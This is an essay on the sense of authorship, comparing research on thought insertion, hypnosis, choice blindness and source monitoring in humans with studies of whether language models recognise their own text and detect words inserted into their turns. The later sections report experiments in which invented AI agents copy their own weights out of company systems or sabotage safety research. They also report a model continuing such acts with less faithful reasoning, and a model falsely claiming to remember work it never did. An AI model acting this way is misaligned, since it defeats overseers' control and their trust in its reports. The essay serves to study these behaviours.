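Researchers can use hypnosis to change how an action feels while keeping the task the same. Terhune and Hedman (2017) write that about 10–15% of people are highly suggestible, and cite evidence that these people can lose the sense of agency about as severely as patients with schizophrenia. In *Using suggestion to model different types of automatic writing*, Walsh, Mehta and colleagues (2014) asked highly suggestible volunteers to think of an ending for a sentence and then write it down. Suggestions about the thinking and the writing had separate effects, so a volunteer could lose the feeling of controlling and owning the thought but keep it for the movement, or the reverse.

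Felt control and felt ownership decreased together in both cases. This gives some support to the philosophers who think patients lose more than agency, but it does not show which loss came first. Suggestions that someone else is the author might well lower both ratings at once.

Walsh, Oakley and colleagues (2015) repeated the procedure in a brain scanner in *The functional anatomy and connectivity of thought insertion and alien control of movement*, the study with the imaginary engineer that Patel discusses. Language areas were less active during suggested thought insertion, and areas that produce voluntary movement were less active when the researchers suggested that someone else controlled the hand. In both conditions the left supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare voluntary actions, was less active than usual. The volunteers scored high for suggestibility, and the researchers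 had told them what to feel, so their ratings may partly reflect a wish to cooperate.

People usually place the start of a voluntary key press slightly earlier than the start of a movement that a machine makes for them. Ganos and colleagues describe an experiment in which Haggard and colleagues suggested to participants under hypnosis that a finger would move by itself. The participants then timed their own voluntary presses as if a machine had made them. A wish to cooperate is less likely to explain this result, because few people would know how to fake it.

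In *Simulated thought insertion*, Olson, Landry and colleagues (2016) used deception instead of hypnosis. They told 60 people that a brain scanner could read and influence thoughts, and used a conjuring trick to make the sham scanner seem to work. In one task, participants chose a two-digit number and the machine appeared to guess it. In the other, the machine appeared to pick a number and put it into their heads. Participants chose freely in both tasks, but they felt less control and took longer to decide when they believed the machine was influencing them.

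Some participants did more than give a low rating. Boing Boing's *Scientist uses magic (and psychology) to implant thoughts and read minds* (2016) quotes one who felt "some kind of force" and another who described a voice "dragging me from the number that already exists in my mind". These reports resemble influenced thinking more than thought insertion, because the second participant still had a number of his own in mind. According to Splinter's *Scientists tricked people into thinking a machine implanted thoughts in their brain*, Olson has said that the participants drew the most reasonable conclusion from what the researchers had told them. If a machine really could insert numbers, a cautious person would also have attributed them to it.

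Patients with psychotic disorders reported more outside influence than healthy people in one such set-up. Eckstein, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Increased feelings of external influence during instructed imaginations*, asked 21 patients and 22 healthy people to picture an object for ten seconds. Sometimes the participants wore a brain-stimulation device or had someone's hand touching theirs, and the researchers told them whether anyone would try to influence the mental image. On a scale from 1 to 9, patients rated the outside influence at 3.4 on average and healthy people at 2.1.

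For healthy people, hearing that someone would attempt to influence them raised the rating by 0.58 points, and the mere presence of the device or hand raised it by 0.36. For patients, the announcement added only 0.21, which was not reliably different from zero, while the presence of the device or hand added 1.24. Patients felt influenced by a device even when the researchers had said that nobody would use it, whereas healthy people took more account of whether it was supposed to be active. In Wegner's terms, another possible cause weakened the patients' sense of authorship just by being present. The study was a small pilot, but it fits the clinical picture of patients who blame a radio in the room or a neighbour's wall.

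### Accepting words one did not say

The opposite mistake is to accept someone else's words as one's own. In 2014 Andreas Lind and colleagues in Sweden had people name the ink colour of printed colour words, so the right answer to "green" printed in grey ink was "grey". Participants heard their own voices through headphones that blocked outside sound. On a few trials the computer replaced what they were saying with a recording of them saying a different colour, so someone who said "grey" heard herself say "green". When the replacements were best timed, participants failed to notice about two thirds of them. In 85% of the unnoticed cases they experienced the inserted word as one they had said.

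Lind and colleagues concluded that speakers often don't know exactly what they are about to say and find out partly by listening. If speakers always compared what they heard with a precise plan, the wrong colour should have stood out every time. But the task favoured the illusion. The printed word competes with the ink colour, so people expect to make slips, and a speaker who hears "green" has good reason to think she made one. The recording was also in her own voice and came at the right moment. Even so, a third of the exchanges failed to fool the speakers, so they must have had some other information about what they had said.

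Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had found in 2005 that people make a similar mistake about their choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On 3 of the 15 trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. Participants detected at most 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected a few seconds earlier. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers call this *choice blindness*.

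After a swap, people gave reasons about as detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave for their real choices. Being able to justify a choice is therefore poor evidence of having made it, and the same caution applies when a language model gives reasons for words that someone else put in its reply. The finding also raises a difficulty for Bortolotti and Broome, who connect being the author of a thought with being able to endorse it and give reasons for it. By that standard, the man was the author of a choice he never made. They could answer that he adopted the choice when he defended it. That is a reasonable use of "author", but it separates authorship from where the choice came from.

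People may not make this mistake about choices that matter to them. The participants had no stake in the faces and no reason to suspect a trick. Someone who had just chosen a house would notice if the estate agent handed her the keys to a different one.

### Is authorship always inferred?

According to *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* (2018), Wegner used cases such as facilitated communication to argue that conscious intentions are never among the causes of the actions they match. The cases don't support so general a claim. Helpers who type without knowing it show that people can act without a conscious intention, but this leaves open whether an intention causes the action when they have one. Wegner and Wheatley mention a plan such as "I'll go when the light turns green", which a driver may later carry out without any feeling of willing it, even though she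 goes because she made the plan.

Wegner could be wrong about that and still right that the feeling of authorship comes from an inference. Aarts and colleagues (2005) give the strongest version of this view. Following Hume, they say that nobody can directly observe a causal connection between an action and its effect, so the feeling of causing something must always be inferred. This is hard to deny, but it settles very little, because a comparator's output is also an inference from evidence. The disagreement is over which evidence the brain uses, and in particular whether it includes signals that an onlooker would not have.

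The experiments can't easily show whether Wegner's conditions matter when people have all their usual information, because they remove some of those signals or make them ambiguous. Two people push one board, one person's fingers lie on another's, or a machine covers the speaker's voice. People then rely on what remains, such as timing and their beliefs about the other person, as the multifactorial account predicts. A better test would have students move the cursor alone, with a normal view of their hands, while a machine occasionally forced a stop. If hearing a word a second earlier still made them feel they had intended the stop, Wegner's conditions would matter even when people have all their usual information.

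For thoughts, however, the inference theory has an advantage over the comparator, because its three conditions require no returning signal. Wegner and Wheatley apply them to a person who is talking about the weather and suddenly thinks "Eat the wax fruit". The thought doesn't match anything he was about to think, so it seems to be someone else's. But a stuck song matches no earlier thought either, and people don't disown it. To explain thought insertion, the theory has to add that exclusivity also fails, meaning that the patient sees another possible source for the thought. Researchers supplied that source in nearly all the experiments, and the theory doesn't explain where Chris came from.

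In facilitated communication, helpers composed whole reports that suited their clients' circumstances while believing that they were only steadying a hand. This required memory, grammar and a sense of what the client might want to say, so a coherent and well-informed text is not a sign that whoever produced it felt like its author. It is less clear whether a person could write that way for long without ever noticing that the words were their own. Most laboratory versions asked for a key press, a number or the end of a sentence, and no one recorded what the helpers felt from one word to the next.

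## Telling one's own words from supplied ones

The helpers in facilitated communication were wrong about the source of words as they typed them. People also make such mistakes later, from memory. A man may tell a joke to the friend he heard it from, or wonder whether he took his pill or only thought about taking it. Psychologists use the term *source monitoring* for judging where a remembered or perceived item came from, including whether one produced it oneself.

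In the standard theory, set out in *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), a memory has no label showing its origin, so people infer the origin from the memory's qualities. Memories of things heard or seen usually contain more detail about sounds, sights, time and place, while memories of things imagined contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. A woman who remembers a remark in a colleague's raspy voice concludes that he made it, but if she remembers searching for the right phrase, she concludes that it was hers. She can also reason about the source, for example by recalling that the colleague was on holiday that week and so probably didn't say it.

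A person may credit her own phrase to someone else if it came easily, because she remembers little effort in producing it. She may also mistake someone else's idea for her own because it feels so familiar, an error psychologists call cryptomnesia.

### Scoring a bias towards "not me"

In a typical experiment, participants read some word pairs in full, such as "bread, butter". For other pairs, they see only the first word and think of the second themselves. Later the experimenter shows them the second words and asks which they read and which they thought of. This tests *reality monitoring*, which means separating what one produced oneself from outside events. *Investigating the roles of medial prefrontal and superior temporal cortex* distinguishes such tests from those in which people decide whether they said a word or only imagined it, or which of two other people said it.

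Participants make an *externalising* error when they attribute their own word to someone else, and an *internalising* error when they claim someone else's. A person with a poor memory will make many errors of both kinds, so a high number of externalising errors does not by itself show a bias. Researchers can separate memory from bias with two measures from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

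Here *H* is the share of her own words that a participant claims, and *F* is the share of supplied words that she claims. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first measure shows how well she tells the sources apart. The second is positive if she leans towards "not me". Three invented participants show the difference:

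| | Own words claimed | Supplied words claimed | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good memory, no bias | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Good memory, bias towards "not me" | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Poor memory, no bias | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

The participant with a poor memory disowns 31% of her own words, nearly twice the first participant's 16%, though she has no bias.

Healthy people also tend to attribute their own words to an outside source. In *Monitoring what is real*, participants made more of these externalising errors than internalising ones, regardless of how the researchers presented the words or what participants did with them. To link this bias to hallucinations, researchers therefore have to show that it is stronger in people who hallucinate.

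### People who hear voices

Brookwell, Bentall and Varese (2013), in *Externalizing biases and hallucinations in source-monitoring, self-monitoring and signal detection studies*, combined results from memory tests, tests in which people say whose voice they are hearing (sometimes their own, altered), and tests in which people listen for a voice in noise. According to *Examining the relationships between cognition and auditory hallucinations* (2024), this analysis and a later one found moderate to large associations between hallucinations and externalising errors. *The Noise in our brain* (2024) adds that psychosis is associated more with externalising errors than with internalising ones.

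The combined result is less informative about memory than it seems. Someone who hears a voice in plain noise is wrong about whether there was a voice, and may need less evidence than other people to report one. Patients with schizophrenia often also do worse at telling apart two external sources, or two internal ones, so some of their externalising errors may come from poor memory for sources in general.

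To avoid the effects of medication and illness, some researchers study healthy people who are prone to hallucinations, but their results conflict. The participants in *The effects of emotional salience, cognitive effort* (2004) tended to credit the experimenter with items they had produced themselves, especially emotional words and words that had taken more effort. But *Testing continuum models of psychosis* reports no reduction in source monitoring ability in healthy people prone to hearing voices. The finding about effort is hard to reconcile with Johnson and colleagues' theory, because effort should leave more traces of mental work and make a word easier to recognise as one's own. Hallucination-prone people may fail to use those traces, but the result doesn't show why.

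A bias toward attributing one's own words to others would explain only part of thought insertion, even if it were well established. Participants in the memory tests judge words from some minutes earlier, whereas Frith's patient disowned "Kill God" while it was happening in his mind. A general bias also doesn't explain why patients disown a few thoughts and keep the rest. Participants in the usual test can answer only "me" or "the experimenter", so one who is unsure that a word was hers has to attribute it to another person. Frith's patient attributed his thought to Chris without being given a choice between the two of them.

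### Recognising text without remembering it

A language model shown a paragraph in a new conversation has no memory of writing it, even if it did. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, calls the task of judging whether it did "amnesic authorship attribution". Similarly, a person handed an anonymous page from her school days might have entirely forgotten writing it but could still consider whether it sounded like her.

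Early results disagreed. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models had some ability to tell their own text from that of people and other models, and that models better at this also preferred their own text more strongly. The same year, Davidson and colleagues used a different set of prompts, found no consistent recognition, and concluded that models picked whichever answer seemed best. Laine and colleagues asked models to tell their own continuations of a text from the original, and only some did clearly better than chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes all three results.

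Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, then tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500. Each model had written a tenth of the texts. When asked whether they had written a given text, the models were right on average 82% of the time for the short texts and 72% for the long ones. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about chance.

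On the long texts, 98% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, though those models had written only 40% of the texts. Models whose reasoning could be read tended to associate good writing with a few famous developers. GPT-5 almost never claimed a text, and in one case reasoned that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". This policy is sensible when someone else wrote nine in ten of the texts, so GPT-5's refusals need not reflect a bias like the one in the memory experiments. GPT-5 also sometimes thought its own name on the list was fake, so a model could have failed that task even if it recognised its own style.

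### Familiar text and the "self" direction

Where models do succeed, they may be relying on how unsurprising a text is. Suppose a model samples words from its own distribution *p* without changing the temperature. The average surprise of its text, as it reads it back, is the entropy *H*(*p*). If another author's words follow a distribution *q*, their average surprise to the model is

*H*(*q*) + *D*(*q* ‖ *p*),

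where *D* measures how far the two distributions differ and is never negative. Say that the model's own text averages 1 bit per token and another author's averages 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 bits. A model that claimed everything below 1.5 bits would get both right. But a nursery rhyme that it had learned in training might average only 0.2 bits, and it would claim that too, much as a person with cryptomnesia claims a familiar idea.

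Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, showed that models gave higher marks than human graders did to text with low *perplexity* (2 raised to the average surprise in bits), whoever had written it. A model could therefore prefer its own text because it is familiar, without recognising it as its own. Low surprise might also lead to both recognition and preference, which would explain the link that Panickssery and colleagues found between them.

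Ackerman and N. Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested whether a small chat model from Meta could recognize its own writing. When they paired the model's continuation of a text with the human original, the model's version had the lower perplexity in 99% of pairs. The model could have identified its own text almost perfectly by choosing the less surprising version, but its choices hardly followed perplexity.

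When shown single texts from four collections, the chat model still distinguished its own from human ones with 52% to 66% accuracy, which was better than chance for all but the lowest figure. The *base model*, the version before Meta trained it to chat, stayed at about 50%. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned what its own writing is like during chat training.

The model seems to have recognised the way chat models write, a narrower conclusion that fits their evidence better. Its summaries were often longer than those of other models, and it used length as a clue. Once the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, it could barely tell its own from those of other chat models, though it could still distinguish them from human text. Recognising that shared style would also help explain the failures that Bai and colleagues found.

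To find what the model used to recognize its own writing, the researchers took texts it had classified correctly and subtracted its average activations for human texts from those for its own. This gave them a direction in its activations. When they added this direction at the middle layers, the model claimed to have written every text, including a news report about election lawsuits. When they subtracted it, the model denied writing any of them. Removing the direction altogether cut its claims from about half of the texts to under 30%.

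They also added the direction only to the text the model was reading, not to its answer. The model then tended to claim that text as its own, even when it had to choose between two texts, so the direction was not just making it more likely to say "yes". But the texts that most activated the direction were cheerful and conversational, and those at the other extreme were unpleasant or highly technical. The direction seems to measure how much a text resembles a chatbot's reply.

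Models' descriptions of their own behaviour are similarly general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, showed models the exact questions of a behavioural test and asked them to predict how they would behave. The predictions correlated with the models' behaviour at 0.24. When the question was about capable AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.28.

Models do have some more specific information about authorship, however. G. and Lindsey (*From Simulation to Enaction*, 2026) found that chat models predict the next token with more confidence when reading their own text than when reading another model's. Surprise doesn't fully explain models' preference for their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models still favoured their own answers among the least surprising quarter of texts, though the preference was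 clear for computer code (a ratio of 1.48) and negligible for medical answers (1.03).

### Words under the model's own label

A model's judgment of a piece of work can depend more on who it is told wrote it than on who did. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes an experiment in which models graded work under true or false labels. In one set of results, they gave other models' work an average of 4.52 when it was labeled correctly and 5.09 when it was labeled as their own. Their own work averaged 5.16 when labeled correctly and 4.60 when labeled as another's. The label changed the average by nearly 0.6 points, and the actual author changed it by less than 0.1. Khullar and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that models judged actions safer and more correct when the actions appeared as their own.

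In an ordinary conversation, the markers that show where each turn begins serve as such a label. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same short description in the model's own turn, in a user's turn, or in a system message, which usually contains a developer's instructions. The researchers had written all the descriptions, so the model had produced none of them.

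They compared the activations for the three versions in 25 open models. In 13 models, the version in the model's own turn stood apart from the other two. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, after the first layer, this version was on average about four times as far from each of the others as they were from each other. The researchers then asked each model who had written the message. Qwen answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for the version in its own turn and at most 0.07 for the others. Seven models could make this distinction, all of them among the 13.

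To test whether the models used this difference, Li and colleagues replaced a small part of the activations for a message in the model's own turn with the values from the user version. In the six models they edited, the share of "you" answers fell to 7% or less. The models could still report the last number in the message, so they had not lost its content. Several also changed roles in a guessing game that depended on who had written an earlier message, though nobody asked them who wrote it.

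A model that understands a message but no longer treats it as its own resembles a patient who has lost the sense of owning a thought. But neither the edited nor the unedited model wrote the message, so only the edited one attributed it correctly. The experiment shows how a model interprets a label.

Part of that label can be just formatting. Qwen's format adds an empty space for reasoning to the model's own turns. When Li and colleagues removed it, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10, although the model still claimed 63% of such messages as its own when it reasoned before answering. Two other models mostly kept claiming the messages in a similar test.

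Models also represent which character is speaking. *Many Are My Names* (2026) finds that in a Gemma model from Google, the four role-play characters it tested share many internal features with the default assistant, while these features are absent when the model tells a story. A model could therefore treat a pirate's lines in a role-play as closer to its own than a pirate's lines in a story, although it generated both.

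### What a memory keeps and what a context keeps

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave the word-pair test to six open models. Each model had to repeat the second word of a complete pair, or supply another word when given only one. When asked immediately where a word had come from, the models identified all of their own words correctly. When asked after a block of 10 or 20 pairs, they correctly identified 48% of their own words and 66% of the supplied ones. Without feedback, they said they had produced 38% of their own words and 24% of the supplied ones. Like people, they tended to say that a word was not theirs, but most of them could hardly tell their own words from supplied ones.

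People in this position have forgotten something, but the models were answering within the same conversation, which should still have contained every pair. However, the models had repeated the supplied words, so both kinds of word appeared in their own turns, and only the user's preceding message showed which was which. The researchers also left the context length at the software's default, so early pairs may have dropped out of the context in the longer sessions. One of the six models, Llama 3.3, did much better than the rest (a *d′* of about 2 in the shorter sessions), so the task was possible.

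People forget most of the exact words they say and hear, but they often remember something about how the words arose, such as the effort of finding a phrase or the sound of someone's voice. A model's context contains the exact words and markers showing whose turn they belong to, but no record of how they got there. If a developer adds a sentence to one of the model's earlier turns, the markers will attribute it to the model. If a woman found a sentence she never said under her name in the minutes of a meeting, she could at least compare it with what she remembered.

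What a model learned in training carries even fewer signs of its origin. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that when a model states a fact found in both its training data and a document it was given, the output doesn't show which source it used. The paper's method compares the model's activations with and without the document, so someone outside the model has to run it twice.

Within a conversation, a model could in principle check how likely it was to have produced a given word, because the earlier text determines what it would have predicted next. The check no longer works if someone copies only the reply into a new conversation, without the text that led up to it.

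## How language models respond to words placed in their turn

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, put words into models' turns and let the models carry on. They then asked the models who had written the words, while the rest of the conversation was still in context.

If a developer starts a chatbot's reply with "I want to take over the world because" and the chatbot won't finish the sentence, it may just be refusing the content, as it was trained to do no matter who wrote the opening. The researchers therefore used low-stakes questions, such as whether to knit a scarf or fold origami. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 of them and rephrased each in seven ways. The researchers kept only the questions on which the model under test chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

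The supplied text was one of three things: the start of the model's reasoning, broken off mid-sentence; the first 25 words or so of its answer, also broken off; or a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice. In each case, the text argued either for or against the option the model usually chose.

The researchers then measured *resistance* and *detection*. A model showed resistance if its final position differed from the one in the supplied text. To measure detection, they asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier content, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They asked the same question about replies that nobody had altered.

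When supplied text argued against its preference, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" in 34% of cases for reasoning, 35% for the opening of an answer and 9% for a complete earlier answer. It never answered "not me" for an untouched reply. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on supplied and untouched text, was therefore between 55% and 68%, where 50% is chance. Four of the other seven models almost never answered "not me" for any text.

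Opus 4.5 thus had a strong bias towards attributing words to itself. Healthy people in the word-pair tests have the opposite bias. Opus 4.5 was more like the speakers in Lind's study, who usually accepted a recorded word as the one they had just said.

In the main tests, the model had written the supplied texts itself, in a separate conversation where the researchers told it to argue for a given option. "Not me" was the right answer only in the sense that the model had not generated the words in the current conversation. A student could truthfully say much the same if a speech she wrote for the other side in a debating exercise were later quoted as her opinion.

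### Rejecting a sentence without disowning it

Detection and resistance had almost nothing to do with each other. Across all the models, places and directions, the correlation between them was 0.08. Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

| Where the text went | Followed the text but answered "not me" | Moved away from the text but answered "me" |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
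| Opening of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| A complete earlier answer | 4% | 28% |

In one case, the earlier answer supplied for Opus 4.5 praised manicured lawns. Asked for a final choice, the model switched to a wildflower garden but still treated the supplied answer as its own, explaining that its first answer had leaned towards "what's conventionally valued".

Models were far more likely to resist inserted text that opposed their preference than text that agreed with it, with odds 6.5 to 32 times higher depending on the model. A large difference was to be expected, because a model could resist text that agreed with it only by abandoning a preference that the researchers had chosen for its stability. Resistance therefore mostly shows that the preference survived the insertion. Opposing text had a much smaller effect on detection, raising the odds by a factor of 1.7 to 3.7 in three of the four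 models that detected more than a little of the inserted text. Opus 4.5 resisted less on questions where its preference was less consistent, but it detected the inserted text about as often.

The researchers repeated the test with 331 questions about ethics and topics such as seeking power. With text in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the time, up from 49% in the earlier test, but its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. In one example, the supplied answer was that waking a niece for school was morally wrong because it disrupted her sleep. Opus 4.5 reversed this and said its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree". Almost none of its replies attributed the objectionable text to anyone else.

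Gallagher and Trigg observed that people who notice something out of character in themselves usually put it down to a mistake, and Opus 4.5 gave the same kind of explanation. Rejecting a sentence because it is out of character is therefore different from recognising that somebody else supplied it. A model can do the first almost perfectly while performing at chance on the second.

### Style, and the reasons models give

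Wang and colleagues also had other models rephrase the supplied texts without changing the argument. The rephrasing multiplied the odds of a "not me" answer by about 5 for Opus 4.5, 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but it hardly affected resistance. When they instead had the text's author imitate five of the model's ordinary answers, detection fell sharply. Opus 4.5's detection rates in the three places dropped from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%.

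The Claude models therefore seem to detect how much a text differs from how they usually write in that setting. This would explain how they could disown text they had written themselves, since they write differently from usual when told to argue for an option. By contrast, rephrasing had no effect on the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, while an opposing preference multiplied the odds of a "not me" answer by 3.7.

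Some models react to a style only when it is very different from their own. When the researchers rewrote the texts in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 disowned 93% of them, but DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, accepted every one as its own.

When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on opposing text in its reasoning rose from 72% to 96%. The researchers had another model classify the reasons Opus 4.5 gave for its "not me" answers. For text in the reasoning, 97% of these explanations cited an odd format, mainly a visible tag that opens a block of reasoning. Opus 4.5 does not normally print this tag when answering a casual question, but the untouched replies that the researchers show for comparison contain it too. To reach 96%, Opus 4.5 must have answered "me" to at least 92% of untouched replies, so if the ones shown are typical, it can't have relied on the tag to tell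 inserted text from its own. Its explanation, like that of the man who liked earrings, sounded reasonable but was probably not the real one.

Some of the other reasons are more believable. Opus 4.5 once pointed out that its reasoning had settled on saltwater while its answer said freshwater, though it had created that evidence itself by departing from the supplied text. Another time, it argued that it could not have said it liked chewy gummies because it has no taste experiences. Anyone reading the conversation could have made that argument, which is based on what an AI could sensibly say.

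### Claiming the successes

The researchers also tested longer transcripts, in which models fixed bugs in real software, carried out simulated office tasks or chatted about everyday subjects. Each model judged some of its own transcripts and some from other models. Opus 4.5 reached 80% on the bug fixes with the simplest wording of the question but 52% on the chats, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 74% on the chats but 41% on the bug fixes. If the models could recognise their own work, their accuracy should not depend so much on the kind of work.

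One cause was that some models, notably GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini models, claimed successful bug fixes as their own more readily than failed ones. When it was shown a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "me" and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

This need not be vanity, because success can be weak evidence of authorship. Suppose, for illustration, that a model fixes 80% of bugs and its rivals fix 50%. If it has no other evidence, a success should raise the probability that it was the author from 50% to about 62% (80 out of 130), and a failure should lower it to about 29% (20 out of 70). The memory that Gemini 2.5 Pro reported was not evidence at all, since the model had done none of the work.

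Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake. It answered "not me" to nearly all the bug fixes, including most of its own successful ones. Of all the results on supplied text, this comes closest to the patient's error, because the model disowned something it did produce. But its answers depended on how the question was worded, whereas no patient is known to have recognized an inserted thought as their own because a clinician rephrased the question. When the wording explained how prefills work and listed signs to look for, Opus 4.6 scored 86%, which required it to identify at least 72% of its own transcripts as its own.

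Formatting also affected Opus 4.5's answers. When the testing software reloaded GPT-5.2's messages, it added hidden tags full of encoded data. The researchers could not see the tags in the on-screen transcripts, but the models received them, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign that it had not written the messages. Removing the tags changed its answers about the chats by 24 percentage points. On the bug fixes, the change was smaller and in the opposite direction, and it may be noise because there were only 47 transcripts on each side.

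### Misaligned transcripts and replaced turns

One experiment in the study used 500 invented transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying its own weights out of a company's systems or sabotaging research. The researchers cut each transcript off shortly before another such act, had a model continue it as though the earlier steps were its own, and then asked it who had produced those steps. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

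Nobody knows how often Opus 4.5 would disown its own misconduct, because researchers can't easily get a model to produce such transcripts for comparison. A model that denied all wrongdoing would score at least as well. The ethical questions make blanket denial a more plausible explanation, since Opus 4.5 rejected nearly everything there while detecting almost nothing. But the two tests differ in length, format and the wording of the question, so the high score could also be due to signs that the transcripts were artificial.

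Here too, models could stop the misconduct without disowning it. GPT-5.2 declined to continue in about 94% of cases, but most models explicitly acknowledged in less than 10% of cases that the earlier steps were wrong. Opus 4.5 did so most often, at about 48%.

To compare models on equal terms, Wang and colleagues also took 198 conversations from public datasets and replaced one of the assistant's turns, usually with text from another model. Fourteen models rated how likely somebody was to have inserted a given turn. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen replaced turn gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen original one, where chance is 0.5. Opus 4.6 did best at 0.80. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, which means it tended to give original turns higher ratings than replaced ones.

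Even 0.80 is not evidence of self-recognition, because none of the tested models had written the original turns. They only had to spot the turn that didn't match the others. It also made little difference which model had written the replacement.

When the researchers only asked models to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of replies from any model mentioned tampering. In one conversation, about coping with a Holocaust denier, the researchers had replaced a turn with an apology for not knowing a piece of software. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of insertion at 100 out of 100 when asked directly, but when asked to continue, it ignored the turn and went on giving advice. In another case, it adopted the formal style of the inserted turn.

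### Altered reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers sometimes edit those steps to see whether the answer depends on them. In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues informally studied whether two open models noticed such edits while solving maths problems. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models rarely flagged an edit, though they were more likely to do so if it contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

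Napa and colleagues extended this to four open models, one of which Cywiński's group had already tested, and three sets of questions. They altered half of the reasoning chains by deleting a chain's second half, adding an irrelevant step, or substituting another model's reasoning about the same problem. Then they asked each model whether anyone had changed its reasoning. When the models were warned that changes were possible, their accuracy was usually only a little above 50%, and often not reliably above it. Without the warning, they did no better than chance.

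The most informative comparison tested models on reasoning chains written by another model. They detected changes to these chains as well as they detected changes to their own, although any special knowledge of how they reason should have helped with their own. When told that a chain contained an irrelevant step, which would look wrong to any reader, they often found it (between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time), but they almost never found a paraphrased or missing step.

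The two studies had similar results for open models, which nearly always accepted what Wang and colleagues put in their turns. Their results differ on whether importance improves detection. Cywiński's models noticed edits more often when the edits affected what they did, as people probably would, but Opus 4.5 detected edits less often when the questions became more serious.

### What developers still allow

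Napa and colleagues suspect that the companies' strongest closed models would do better than the open ones, but those companies don't let outsiders write into a model's hidden reasoning. Even ordinary prefills are becoming harder to use. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) reports that Claude models from version 4.6 onwards do not accept them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), they can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the first half of a sentence to finish, but because of this restriction they tested Opus 4.6 only on complete earlier turns.

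*What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that when a developer sends back a block of the model's reasoning, Anthropic's software now also checks whether any earlier part of the conversation has changed since the model produced it. If it has, newer accounts get an error by default. Anthropic applies the check to every account using Claude Fable 5.2, which it launched in November. The check is a more reliable safeguard than asking a model what it wrote, but it doesn't tell the model who wrote the text, because the software either refuses the request or removes the reasoning.

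Developers publish some measurements of how their models continue supplied transcripts. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a commentary on the document that Anthropic released with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, reports a test that placed the model partway through a series of small acts compromising safety research. The model continued them more often than earlier models did, and its written reasoning became less faithful as it did so. The test measures whether the model resists continuing the acts, not whether it would have called the earlier ones its own, which could go either way on the evidence from Opus 4.5. The result also complicates Wang and colleagues' finding that newer models were less likely to continue misconduct.

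### Endorsement, context or inference

Resisting supplied words looks much like failing to endorse a thought, which Fernández, and Bortolotti and Broome, use to partly explain thought insertion. But if models disowned words because they didn't endorse them, they should say "not me" mainly about positions they reject, and only Gemini 3 Flash came close to that. When Opus 4.5 rejected a supplied moral judgement and blamed its own overthinking, it resembled the parent who is horrified by the image of her baby falling but never doubts that the image is hers. It was more like the patient who took his alien thoughts to be solemn messages from God, if we assume he accepted them, when it followed a supplied opening and then answered "not me".

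Context explains more. Sterzer and his colleagues think that a thought seems inserted when it departs from what its context led the brain to expect, and the Claude models are best at detecting departures from the surrounding text or their usual style. But on Sterzer's account, the patient first finds the thought strange and then looks for an explanation. A model that continues a conversation past an absurd interruption without comment shows no sign of having found it strange.

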